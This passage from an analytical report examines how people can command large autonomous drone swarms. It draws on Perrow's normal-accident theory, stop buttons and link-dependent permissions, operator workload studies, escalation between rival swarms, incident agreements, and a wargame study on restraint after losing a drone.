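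Interactive complexity, by contrast, favours decentralised control. When small failures combine unexpectedly, no procedure covers the result. In Perrow's view, only operators close to the trouble can work out what is happening, so they need the authority to improvise, even if that means breaking a rule.

A system that is complex and tightly coupled needs both arrangements at once. *Book Review* (Piccard, 2011), a set of course notes on *Normal Accidents*, describes this conflict in a nuclear plant, where operators must avoid actions whose consequences nobody has analysed but also respond quickly and correctly to unforeseen failures. The notes conclude that all nuclear plants will therefore be "badly run" in one way or another.

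Perrow's reasoning leads to a different recommendation for each quadrant of the chart.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Centralize, because procedures cover the likely failures and people must carry them out at once | Centralize for speed and decentralize for understanding, which conflict |
| Loose coupling | Either arrangement can work | Decentralize, because people have the time and room to improvise |

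Perrow found that risky systems usually erred towards centralization, which designers and managers tend to prefer. He saw no clear solution except massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient.

Whether people or the drones should decide depends on the swarm's design and on what has failed. Central authority suits a scripted light show because its interactions are linear. In a coastal search, the drones can divide up a lost member's strip themselves, because the swarm is loosely coupled for that kind of loss. The dilemma between central and local control arises when a disturbance that nobody understands can cross the whole swarm in under a second.

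### Do local machine decisions solve it?

A swarm seems able to combine local authority with immediate response, which Perrow thought was hard to do. Each drone decides on the spot, in a fraction of a second, and the decisions are consistent because every drone follows the same rules.

Perrow valued local operators for being close to the trouble, but also because they could notice something that did not fit, think of a new explanation and depart from their instructions. He wrote that the whole core at Three Mile Island could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. This newcomer had not spent those two hours relying on the crew's mistaken explanation.

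A drone following local rules can do only what its design or training allows. According to Manson, the drone boat in the towing accident kept following its keep-away rule even though it was tied to another boat. A person at the helm could have seen the line, realised that pulling was useless and stopped.

Local rules are also more centralized than they look. In *Book Review*, centralized control means that engineers write procedures for operators to follow, and a drone's software fits that description reasonably well. Designers make a decision before launch, and 100 drones carry it out wherever they are. This gives the swarm the speed and consistency that tight coupling requires, but not the improvisation that complexity requires.

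Machine learning weakens this objection. A drone trained on thousands of varied failures may cope with one its designers never listed, and capable software could diagnose faults a tired operator would miss. But drones that run the same model share its blind spots, so none of them can do what the newcomer did at Three Mile Island and spot a problem the others missed. Testers can measure how much the training helps by leaving some kinds of failure out of the training and then causing those failures in flight.

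### Does a stop button restore central control?

Another proposal would let the drones follow their rules but give one commander a button that stops them all. Its main advantage is that the commander needs to know only that something is wrong, whereas fixing the fault requires knowing what it is. A stop button might have let the towboat's captain prevent the capsize.

A stop order works only on the drones that receive it. If each of 100 drones has an independent 95 percent chance of receiving the order, an average of five will keep going, and the chance that all 100 stop is only about 0.6 percent. Sending the order three times raises that chance to almost 99 percent if the losses are independent, but jamming or a failed base station can block all three.

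The Raytheon team had a similar problem at Fort Campbell on 17 November 2021, the windy day when its network kept failing. Adams and colleagues report that the commander launched the mission plan at 1:31 p.m. and that older-model drones began falling almost immediately. The display was not receiving data from the vehicles, and the commander could not issue orders until it did. Teammates were asking for a recall, but the commander could not start one until 1:37. The commander had full authority and the team knew which order it wanted to give, but it still lost about six minutes.

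Delay matters even when the link works. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a display for supervising drones, divides an operator's awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. With a stop button, the operator doesn't need to understand a problem as fully, but still has to perceive it. By the time they do, a wrong turn may already have spread to every drone, as in the honeycomb example.

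Limited understanding can also keep a commander from pressing the button. According to *Book Review*, operators who make a tentative diagnosis and see a few results that fit it tend to forget that it was tentative. A commander who thinks a swarm is avoiding a real aircraft may let it continue when it is actually reacting to a false reading. Pressing the button can be a mistake too. Hälterlein notes that too much interference may cause the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In Melbourne, the pilot ordered the drones to hover, but they could not hold their position in the wind.

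It is safer to give each drone permission to act for a limited time and require a fresh signal before it can continue. The mission then ends if the link fails, without anyone having to send an order. If permission lasts 60 seconds and the drones fly at 20 metres per second, a drone that loses contact just after a renewal can travel at most 1.2 kilometres before it has to land or turn back.

The drawback is that an enemy can end the mission by jamming the link for a minute. Commanders who expect jamming will want longer permissions, but each extra minute adds 1.2 kilometres to the distance a drone can travel out of contact.

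### The high-reliability reply

Some organizational theorists think Perrow's dilemma is manageable. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which had avoided catastrophe while running hazardous technology. These included US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. In their view, an organization can centralize its goals and decentralize its actions. Leaders make safety a priority and train everyone to share it, and the people closest to a problem have the authority to respond. The usual hierarchy applies in routine work, but in a crisis authority passes to whoever has the relevant expertise, regardless of rank.

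The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists other features of these organizations, such as independent channels of communication, constant training, learning from near misses and imagining possible failures. In an article for Air University, Captain Thomas Enloe of the US Air Force applies a similar division of authority to swarms, with central command and decentralized execution. Enloe compares a drone with a pilot, who is told to fly in formation but does not need to be told to avoid hitting the leader.

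The comparison makes the drone sound more capable than it is. A pilot understands that keeping a distance is meant to prevent accidents and can tell when following the rule would cause one, which the drone boat under tow apparently could not do.

High-reliability methods are more promising for the people around a swarm. A towboat captain or safety spotter may be closer to a problem than the commander, so either should be able to stop the drones. Crews can also rehearse failures and report near misses. But crews need a lot of experience to count as highly reliable. Roberts suggested reserving the term for organizations that could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not. By comparison, the Raytheon team completed 20 sessions at its final exercise.

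Perrow, who had a stake in the outcome, reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, and organizations often failed to learn from accidents because group interests interfered. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that Perrow is too pessimistic, but also that high-reliability theory oversimplifies the problem.

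Even small crews can be unclear about who has authority. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) examines a five-day course for operators of Valkyrie, a Norwegian military drone system. Trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between two roles, one for setting tasks and watching the mission, and the other for handling launches, landings and batteries. They sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, which delayed their work.

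At times the trainees also had more alerts than they could handle, and they were unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether a drone would persist with its task. The drones' automatic responses to lost links and low batteries worked reliably. The detailed analysis covers sessions on a single day, so it cannot establish how common these problems are. It suggests, however, that using fewer drones will not by itself make clear who has authority.

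### Four ways to command a swarm

How much one person can control depends on what that person has to decide. Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many drones a person can manage. It compares activity time, which is how long a drone can work usefully after an instruction, with interaction time, which is how long the person spends giving the instruction. In its simplest form:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

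If each instruction takes 20 seconds to give and keeps a drone busy for ten minutes, one person can manage 30 drones, provided they need attention at different times. If a gust disturbs all 30 at once, the last one waits almost ten minutes for help. Fan-out, the number of drones one person can manage, is therefore a better guide to routine work than to accidents.

**Individual drones.** Commanding drones one by one gives the most precise control but becomes too slow as the swarm grows. At 20 seconds each, instructing 100 drones takes about 33 minutes, longer than the Raytheon team's drones could fly on one battery.

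**Group tasks.** A person can instead order a group to search a building and let software assign the drones. The Raytheon team's commanders could name particular vehicles, choose a labelled group or let the software choose. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when letting the software choose was unsafe. The software would assign real or simulated drones to the same task, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

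In CODE, a DARPA programme for groups of uncrewed aircraft, the aircraft recommended joint actions and a supervisor approved or rejected them. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, CODE's trials included flights without communications or GPS. A supervisor who is out of contact cannot approve a new action, so the aircraft have to rely on earlier instructions.

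**Limits on area and time.** Enloe proposes shaping a swarm's behaviour through its size, fuel limits, avoidance manoeuvres and the airspace it may enter. These limits can keep working without a link, and they take effect without anyone having to diagnose a fault. But they do not determine what the swarm does within that airspace.

**Choice of behaviour.** The commander can also select a tested pattern, or play, such as surrounding a building. Adams told Oregon State University that a commander picks a play and makes minor adjustments, "like a quarterback would in the NFL". A play is useful only if the swarm can carry it out in current conditions and change to another in time. The flights near Bordeaux showed that some changes are slow.

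| Command by | If the link fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individual drone | Each drone follows its fallback | Too slow for a large group |
| Group task | The group may be able to finish its task | Software may choose the wrong drones |
| Limits on area and time | The limits still apply if each drone stores them | Behaviour inside the limits can still be harmful |
| Choice of behaviour | The last behaviour may continue | It may no longer suit the conditions |

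Commanders can combine these methods. It makes sense to set limits first and then choose tasks or behaviours within them, because limits can contain a failure that nobody understands. Controlling individual drones is most useful for exceptions, as long as these do not all arise at once.

### One person and about 100 vehicles

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 vehicles. They studied the Raytheon team's two commanders during 12 sessions in November 2021. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Software used these data to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload.

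| Period | Workload estimates | Share in overload |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 sessions | 12,181 | 3 percent |
| 16 November, while visitors watched | 432 | 16 percent |
| 16 November, after most visitors left | 1,216 | 5 percent |
| 17 November, noon to 2 p.m. | 1,250 | 6 percent |

The average workload was about 47, well below the threshold, but overload was more common during difficult periods. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the commander was trying to issue orders during the network trouble of 17 November. That episode matters more to an accident analyst than the average does, because a commander is most needed when the system is failing.

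The study shows that an expert with a support crew can direct about 100 vehicles, some of them simulated, but not that one person can diagnose an unfamiliar failure among them. Both commanders had helped develop the system and normally used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Other people changed batteries, watched for hazards and ran the central software. The workload figures are approximate because the headset prevented the researchers from measuring visual workload and they had to use values from a model.

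*GURU* draws on this study to argue that people should stop piloting continuously and instead set the mission and its constraints, authorise actions and handle exceptions. This divides routine work sensibly, but handling exceptions is the hardest part of Perrow's dilemma. A commander in this role has little to do while the swarm works well, and may suddenly have to explain a failure the software could not resolve.

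A second commander may help. In the last session, the Raytheon team's two commanders split their part of the site between east and west, and the one whose workload was measured never reached overload. But neither could see an order the other was preparing. Near the end, both were sending vehicles to the east side and had to coordinate by talking. The researchers had no workload data for the other commander, so the arrangement may have shifted some of the work instead of reducing it.

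Losing drones does not necessarily make supervision easier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, they tended to rate their workload at least as high as when its size had stayed constant. After small increases, they tended to rate it the same or lower.

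Larger changes had a different effect. When the swarm grew by eight drones, accuracy fell and the differences in workload largely disappeared. Hunt and colleagues tested only monitoring, which software can often do, and they note that no single swarm size is manageable for every task. Still, when a swarm loses drones a few at a time, its operator's workload may fall less than one would expect from the number lost.

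### Temporary hierarchies

Robots can also organise some of the command structure themselves. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, robots form a temporary hierarchy, with one robot at the top coordinating those below. Information passes up the hierarchy and instructions pass down. If the top robot fails, another can replace it, and a large group can split into smaller ones, each with its own leader. The researchers tested the approach on real ground and aerial robots and on simulated swarms of up to 250 robots.

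A hierarchy can spread instructions quickly. Suppose each drone can direct up to five others. In a swarm of 100, one drone is at the top, five are on the next level, 25 on the third and the remaining 69 on the fourth. An instruction from the top reaches every drone in three steps, which takes 0.3 seconds if the drones update ten times a second. If the branches are roughly equal, losing one of the five drones just below the top cuts off about 19 others until they find a new connection.

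This arrangement lets the swarm coordinate its response without depending permanently on one machine, but a false reading by the temporary leader can also reach every drone in 0.3 seconds. The leader may have more information than the other drones, but if it runs the same software, it is no better at explaining something new. The hierarchy therefore helps the swarm respond quickly and consistently, but people still have to do most of the improvising.

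*Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (Perrow, 1999) recommends dividing complex, tightly coupled systems into units connected by monitored links, even though this reduces efficiency. A swarm of 100 could fly as ten groups of ten, each with its own area and radio channel, and only the group leaders would exchange messages between groups. Software could monitor those messages, block any instruction that would send a group out of its area, and hold unusual instructions until a person had checked them.

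Splitting the swarm into groups makes it harder for a disturbance to spread, but spare drones can no longer move freely where they are needed. Perrow had this kind of redesign in mind, because it loosens the coupling between groups and so gives people more time to improvise.

### US policy and practice

US military thinking moved towards indirect control well before large drone swarms existed. Hälterlein describes a 1996 revision of Marine Corps doctrine that treated command and control as continuous adaptation. Major John Schmitt, who led the revision, argued that the aim was to keep an organization close to being "out of control", where it would be most adaptive. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, whose work for the RAND Corporation helped popularize military swarming, also favoured decentralization but insisted that someone must keep "topsight", an overall view of the situation.

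Under the US position that Hälterlein described in October 2025, people should be able "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they do not have to make every tactical decision. A person can set the mission and let the machines carry it out, while keeping the option to abort. The wording does not specify how many drones one person may supervise or how much time that person must be given to intervene.

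According to *GURU*, US civil rules bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. CODE and OFFSET, by contrast, were designed for one commander to supervise many vehicles.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could cover different arrangements. A commander might approve each target individually, or approve a type of target across a whole area for an hour. Even individual approval can become a formality if requests arrive too quickly. Suppose a swarm sends a request every 10 seconds and the commander needs 15 seconds to judge each one. After 10 minutes, the commander has judged 40 of 60 requests, and the newest will wait about five minutes for an answer.

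The commander can catch up on requests by spending less time on each or approving several together, but either choice reduces the judgement behind each approval. A fast enemy can add to the time pressure. An assessor should therefore record how long the commander has for each decision and how often they reject a request. If the commander has no time to reject requests, the only effective human judgement is what people decided before launch about the area, duration and permitted targets.

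## Assessing what happens when two swarms meet

A commander who already has little time to judge each request has even less when the enemy also flies a swarm. Each side's drones then respond to the enemy's drones as well as to their own neighbours, and neither commander controls the result. Perrow's industrial cases have no equivalent to this interaction. Scharre points out that everyone who runs a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, while a military system has to work against an opponent who wants it to fail.

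### How two loosely coupled swarms become tightly coupled

Suppose two swarms can each lose drones with little effect, so both score as loosely coupled for that kind of loss. When they come within sensor range of each other, a drone in swarm A moves, a camera or radar in swarm B detects the movement, and B's software repositions its drones. A's sensors detect that response, and A's drones move again. This feedback loop runs through the air between the swarms, so it isn't in either side's design drawings.

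The loop ranks high on both interactive complexity and coupling. Neither side knows the other's rules, so even an engineer who had read all of A's software could not predict what the two swarms would do together. The swarms can respond to each other within fractions of a second, and nobody has the authority to pause both. A's commander can order a retreat, but B's drones will keep reacting to A's drones as they withdraw.

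Spare drones do not loosen this kind of coupling, because the survivors keep reacting when a drone is lost. An enemy can also connect groups within a swarm that were kept separate. Suppose A flies as ten groups that exchange almost no messages, as Perrow's advice on redesign favours. If one group turns and B shifts to meet it, the other nine may respond to B's shift, which would spread the disturbance through all of A. An assessor should therefore treat both swarms as one system and reassess its complexity and coupling.

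Something similar happened in Iraq in 2003, without any swarm or enemy. A Patriot battery's radar locked onto a US F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery and destroyed its radar. People were involved on both sides. Nobody died, according to Scharre, and the exchange went no further.

### Losing control of a battle and starting a war

A tactical loss of control happens within a battle, when drones move, fire or use up their ammunition in ways that neither commander intended. Escalation happens between states, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) uses the term for a step from peace to war or to a higher level of violence, especially from conventional to nuclear weapons.

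Two swarms could destroy each other over empty sea in a minute without starting a war, if both governments took no further action. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck and destroyed an uncrewed US aircraft over the Black Sea, and the two countries did not go to war, as Shugart recounts in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024). A government could also start a war over a single drone that did exactly what its commander ordered.

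Perrow's chart can help with the tactical problem, which depends on how parts interact and how fast. Escalation also depends on what leaders believe about an incident and what they want, and it usually requires a person to decide. Evidence that two swarms could run out of control is therefore only part of a case that they could start a war.

### A toy model

A toy model with invented numbers shows how the loop could run away. It reduces each swarm to the size of its last move and assumes that each answers the other's last move with one of its own. Suppose a gust pushes swarm A 10 metres towards swarm B. B's answer is *b* times as large as A's move, and A's next answer is *a* times as large as B's. One round consists of an answer from each side, so:

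disturbance after *n* rounds = 10 metres × (*a* × *b*)ⁿ

If each swarm responds to the other's last move with one 0.8 times as large, the disturbance shrinks to 64 percent of its previous size each round. If each response is 1.2 times as large, the disturbance grows by 44 percent a round and is about 38 times its original size after ten rounds.

| Rounds | Both answer at 0.8 | Both answer at 1.2 |
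|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 metres | 10 metres |
| 1 | 6.4 metres | 14.4 metres |
| 5 | 1.1 metres | 62 metres |
| 10 | 0.1 metres | 383 metres |

Stability depends on the product of the two swarms' factors, so neither side can guarantee it alone. If one swarm has a factor of 0.8 and its opponent has a factor of 1.2, the product is 0.96 and the disturbance dies out. If the opponent's factor is 1.5, the product is 1.2 and the disturbance grows about sixfold in ten rounds.

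Testing either swarm alone would not reveal this. If A flies past a target that doesn't react, it responds only once, whatever its factor. Flying A against a copy of itself creates the feedback loop, but a swarm with a factor of 0.8 would pass that test and still become unstable against the opponent at 1.5. The most useful test would need the enemy's software. Without it, testers can simulate opponents with a range of factors and find where instability starts. A swarm at 0.8 stays stable against opponents up to 1.25, and a swarm at 0.5 against opponents up to 2, but the swarm with the lower factor also responds more weakly to a real attack.

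The delay before each swarm responds affects how much time an operator has to step in. If each response takes half a second, ten rounds of both swarms responding last ten seconds. If each swarm waits 30 seconds before responding, ten rounds last ten minutes, which may be long enough. Waiting helps only if the drones then act on fresh measurements, since acting on old ones can cause oscillation even within one swarm.

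A threshold makes a swarm ignore small moves. If both swarms ignore any move under 20 metres, neither responds when the gust shifts one of them by 10 metres. A 25-metre shift does trigger a response, and at a factor of 1.2 the moves grow as before. Two such swarms could patrol near each other for months without incident, then respond to each other with larger and larger moves on a windy day.

Limited ammunition caps the damage but doesn't restore control. Suppose the swarms respond to each other with shots instead of movements, each response is again 1.2 times the last and comes half a second later, and each swarm has 50 shots. If one swarm fires five shots by mistake, the other fires six, and both run out within five seconds. In a real fight, each hit would also remove a drone that could have fired back, so the exchange might end sooner. In Scharre's most extreme case, a single faulty weapon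 likewise keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

### Altmann and Sauer's crisis argument

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, describe how such a loop could lead to war. They expect speed to decide fights between swarms, which gives each side a reason to leave the fastest decisions to software. In their scenario, both sides deploy swarms close together during a severe political crisis. At any sign of attack, the software has a fraction of a second to evade or counterattack before it loses its drones. The apparent attack could be a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, an unexpected move by the other side or a simple malfunction. Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody can test such an encounter beforehand or work out all its possible outcomes.

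They contrast this with the Cold War, when people had time to catch false alarms. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five US missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight on clouds had caused the satellites to register launches. Ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and bombers took hours. Two swarms a kilometre apart, each flying towards the other at 20 metres per second, would meet in 25 seconds.

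Altmann and Sauer cite civilian cases in which interactions between competing programs escalated out of control. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon climbed to $23.7 million within weeks because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. Reasonable pricing rules could have produced this. If one program charged 1 percent less than its rival and the other 25 percent more, the price would rise by about 24 percent a round and go from $50 to $23.7 million in about 61 rounds. Nobody bought the book, and one seller eventually intervened.

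The argument is convincing that control could be lost, but weaker that war would follow. It depends on governments letting swarms counterattack without a person's approval before a war has begun. If the software is only allowed to evade, the swarms move apart and the disturbance should fade. The pressure to use drones before losing them should also be lower for attritable drones, which are cheap enough to lose, though whether their cheapness makes an attack more tempting is a separate question. Altmann and Sauer themselves say that escalation need not follow in every case, and that the mechanism does not operate when only one side has autonomous weapons.

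Rivals could reduce the danger by telling each other the rules their swarms follow, but Scharre explains that they are unlikely to, because an enemy who can predict a system's behaviour can exploit it. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking. If a swarm always backs away from a close approach, for example, an enemy can herd it away from the ship it is guarding. Keeping the rules secret protects against this but makes an accidental clash more likely. Enemies can also feed a swarm false data, so a commander who sees it behave strangely may be unable to tell an accident from an attack.

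### The flash crash and its circuit breakers

Scharre, like Altmann and Sauer, compares such encounters with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. In Scharre's summary, the official inquiry traced the start to an automated order that completed a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to it, and prices fell rapidly. Others have disputed this account. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and independent research points to several causes acting together.

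The comparison is a good one in some respects. Rival firms wrote the programs, kept them secret and ran them faster than people could follow. If manipulation did contribute, the comparison with war is even closer, because someone was exploiting how other people's programs would react.

Stock markets also have circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices fall too quickly. Altmann and Sauer write that these stopped the slide in 2010 and that the authorities have improved them since. They are used regularly, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 were triggered across several exchanges. They work because a regulator has authority over every trader, whereas in war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'".

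A commander can still fit a circuit breaker to one swarm, such as a rule that drones that have fired ten shots in ten seconds must hold their fire until a person approves more. In the toy model this ends the loop, because a factor of zero on either side is enough to stop it. But if the other swarm is attacking on purpose, it can destroy the one that has stopped. Each side therefore has a reason to give its breaker a high threshold or leave it out, even if both sides would be safer with breakers.

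The flash crash is good evidence that competing programs can fail together in ways their owners did not intend, but it provides no estimate of how often swarms would do so. Prices can also recover after a pause in trading, whereas deaths in battle are permanent.

### Swarm against swarm in tests

On 9 February 2017, researchers from Georgia Tech and the Naval Postgraduate School flew two autonomous swarms against each other at Camp Roberts in California. Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* (2017) presents this as the first live engagement between two swarms. Each team launched ten small foam-winged planes of the same type, but two aircraft had technical problems, leaving ten against eight. The teams had written different software for making decisions, cooperating and communicating. The aircraft were unarmed, so a computer on the ground determined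 when one was in a position to attack another. People sent only high-level commands, and safety pilots stood by to take over.

The teams flew three sorties to compare their algorithms. Georgia Tech named no winner and did not report whether the swarms' reactions to each other grew or faded. The design removed much of the danger that Altmann and Sauer describe. Each aircraft received the others' positions from GPS tracking, so there was little chance of mistaking a glint for a rocket. The organisers could also stop both sides.

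Later that year, students from three US military academies fought larger battles at the same site. DARPA (2017) reports that they flew 25 aircraft a side, both fixed-wing and quadcopter, and that the Naval Academy won after three days. Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* (2017) describes the format as a version of capture the flag. The Naval Postgraduate School's plan, *A Swarm vs. Swarm Autonomous Systems Grand Challenge Competition*, called for 50 aircraft a side, with each team defending something valuable on the ground. That would create 2,500 pairs of opposing drones, compared with 80 in the ten-against-eight flights.

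Contests like these show which tactics win, but to measure coupling, testers would have to push one drone a known distance off course and record how far each side moved in response, round after round. The OFFSET exercise of November 2021 could not substitute for this test because the organisers kept the two fleets largely apart.

Simulation lets researchers repeat a battle many times. Georgia Tech's team first tried its tactics in a simulator that ran 30 times faster than real time, so 1,000 ten-minute battles would take under six hours. It then tested promising tactics in a more detailed simulation that ran the software on the aircraft's own computers. But whoever runs a simulation has to supply the opponent's rules, which a commander would not know. *The Dynamics of Interacting Swarms*, the mathematical study of delay mentioned earlier, modelled two swarms colliding. They could merge into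 one flock, circle together or scatter, depending on how strongly they interacted, the angle at which they met and the delay. Small changes in the conditions led to quite different outcomes, even though the swarms were not trying to destroy each other.

### Combat evidence from 2025 and 2026

The reports from Ukraine described earlier do not include two swarms reacting to each other. A demonstration in Maryland also involved only one swarm, and its target did not respond. According to InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg report (2026), an operator marked five spots on a Cold War tank and pressed a button, and five quadcopters flew the last 200 metres on their own and hit it with chalk bombs.

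Armed forces might well keep quiet about a clash between swarms, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that none has occurred. The conditions for one may be developing around Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms* reports that the island has completed flight simulations of swarms meant to counter Chinese pressure short of war, and plans trials over the sea. Liang's *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (2026) reports that a state-owned Chinese electronics company says China is moving from small demonstrations to systematic deployment, though the company has an interest in saying so.

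### Slow drones, short battles and leaders who can stop

Drones move far more slowly than share prices. In the toy model, a drone flying at 20 metres per second needs 19 seconds to cover the 383 metres of the tenth round. If each side finishes its move before the other answers, ten rounds take nearly two minutes instead of ten seconds. After the first ten seconds, the disturbance has grown only to about 43 metres, so an attentive operator could still intervene. This objection is strong when the swarms respond only to movement, but much weaker when they respond to radar locks, jamming or gunfire.

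Small drones also do limited damage because those like the Raytheon team's soon run out of battery and, according to Altmann and Sauer, very small ones can carry a few hundred grams at most. A runaway battle between such swarms would probably be short and local. Altmann and Sauer note, however, that small charges could still matter a great deal if drones hit political leaders or sensitive military equipment.

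Leaders can also choose to stop. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reports the argument that militaries want weapons that work and that leaders avoid giving up control over escalation. That argument is mainly about nuclear forces, where the motive for caution is strongest, and commanders may be less careful with cheap drones. Horowitz also considers the evidence too limited to settle the question either way. Shugart suggests that losing machines instead of people could even ease the pressure to escalate, because each side can accept the loss and back down.

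Shugart, however, warns that naval warfare in the missile age rewards whoever strikes effectively first, so an accident between US and Chinese forces could spiral quickly. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that a group of US and Chinese experts fears leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. But their scenarios involve cyber operations and interference with nuclear command, and a fight between small drones far from such targets should leave governments more time. The objections therefore weaken the case for accidental war more than the case for losing control of a battle.

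### Agreements on incidents

The best-developed proposal is an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which Horowitz and Scharre put forward in a report for the think tank CNAS (2021). It is modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their ships and set up regular consultations. The new agreement would set rules for how autonomous systems behave near each other and could include a hotline.

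The main attraction of rules on drone behaviour is that other countries can check compliance from outside. No armed force will hand over its software, but anyone with a radar can see whether a drone keeps its distance. One possible rule is a "shoot-second" posture, in which autonomous systems fire only after someone has fired on them. If every side follows it and every sensor works, no exchange begins. A false reading of incoming fire would start one, so the rule would be safer if it also limited the size of the reply. In the toy model, the exchange cannot grow if neither side answers with more than it received.

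The CNAS report also proposes marking systems to show how autonomous they are, but an enemy would have good reason to use false markings. The report warns that rules fail when obeying them is dangerous. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to follow the established rules for attacking ships, and navies abandoned those rules. Militaries could likewise abandon a rule that makes a swarm wait while an enemy closes in.

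Shugart found that existing rules cover uncrewed craft poorly. The Russian pilot's manoeuvres over the Black Sea would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the US aircraft had been crewed. The US–Chinese memorandum of 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air appears to leave out uncrewed warships. It tells commanders not to shine lasers at people but does not mention blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. A companion text on aircraft gives little guidance on encounters between two uncrewed aircraft.

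Shugart would extend these texts and add a signal that a craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under control. Such a signal could help a government tell an accident from an ordered action, but only if that government believes it. An attacker could send it too, and a drone with an undetected fault would not send it. Shugart accepts that confidence-building measures do not restrain a state that escalates deliberately, and says scenario exercises indicate that the measures may not work in a full-blown crisis.

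Altmann and Sauer considered a stricter agreement that would limit or forbid encounters between swarms. They thought states with such weapons would refuse it because it would require them to give up too much military capability. They preferred a ban on autonomous weapons.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that these arrangements lack enforcement and verification. From 18 to 20 November, officers from both countries met in Shanghai and reviewed how the 2014 memorandum was working. The published notice does not mention uncrewed craft (China Military Online, *China, US hold annual session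 of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement*, 2026). Horowitz argues that these maritime talks could be a starting point for an incidents agreement.

A hotline can help governments decide what a clash meant, but it cannot stop one that lasts five seconds. Preventing such a clash requires restrictions that apply before the swarms meet, and the simplest is a minimum distance between them. The CNAS report suggests keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas, but acknowledges that states will find this hardest to agree on in the disputed places where it matters most. If two swarms 10 kilometres apart flew towards each other at 20 metres per second each, their commanders would have just over four minutes to call them back, compared with about 12 seconds if the swarms started 500 metres apart.

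## Judging whether expendable drones make people more or less careful

Rules that keep swarms apart work only if commanders want to hold back, and cheap drones can make them more or less willing to do so. Losing a drone kills nobody on the owner's side and the owner can buy another, so a government can decide not to respond to the loss. But for the same reasons, a commander may be quicker to launch drones, fly them close to an opponent or leave decisions to their software.

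The first effect resembles loose coupling, but the slack is political rather than technical, because a shootdown no longer forces a response. UNIDIR (2023) warns of the second effect, that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. Both can be true, since the first concerns how people respond to losing a drone and the second concerns their earlier decision to use force.

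### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

The best evidence on restraint after a loss comes from *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer. The paper describes seven games with 28 participants who had military experience. Each team of three to five acted as a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

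In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

None of the teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred measures such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border. One of them agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." A colonel on one of the teams that lost a crew said, "The gloves are off", and two of those teams also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

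The split is unlikely to be luck, even with only seven games. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever type of aircraft they lost, random assignment would have had a 1 in 35 chance of putting all three in the crewed group. The assignment was not perfectly random, because four people who arrived unregistered formed their own team.

The drone teams held back mainly because they saw the loss as minor and feared that a strike would escalate the crisis. They did not want to ignore the loss, since that might invite more attacks. One team agreed to destroy the missile site but then talked it over and chose a show of force instead, a change that depended on having time to reconsider.

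### What officers would do after a loss

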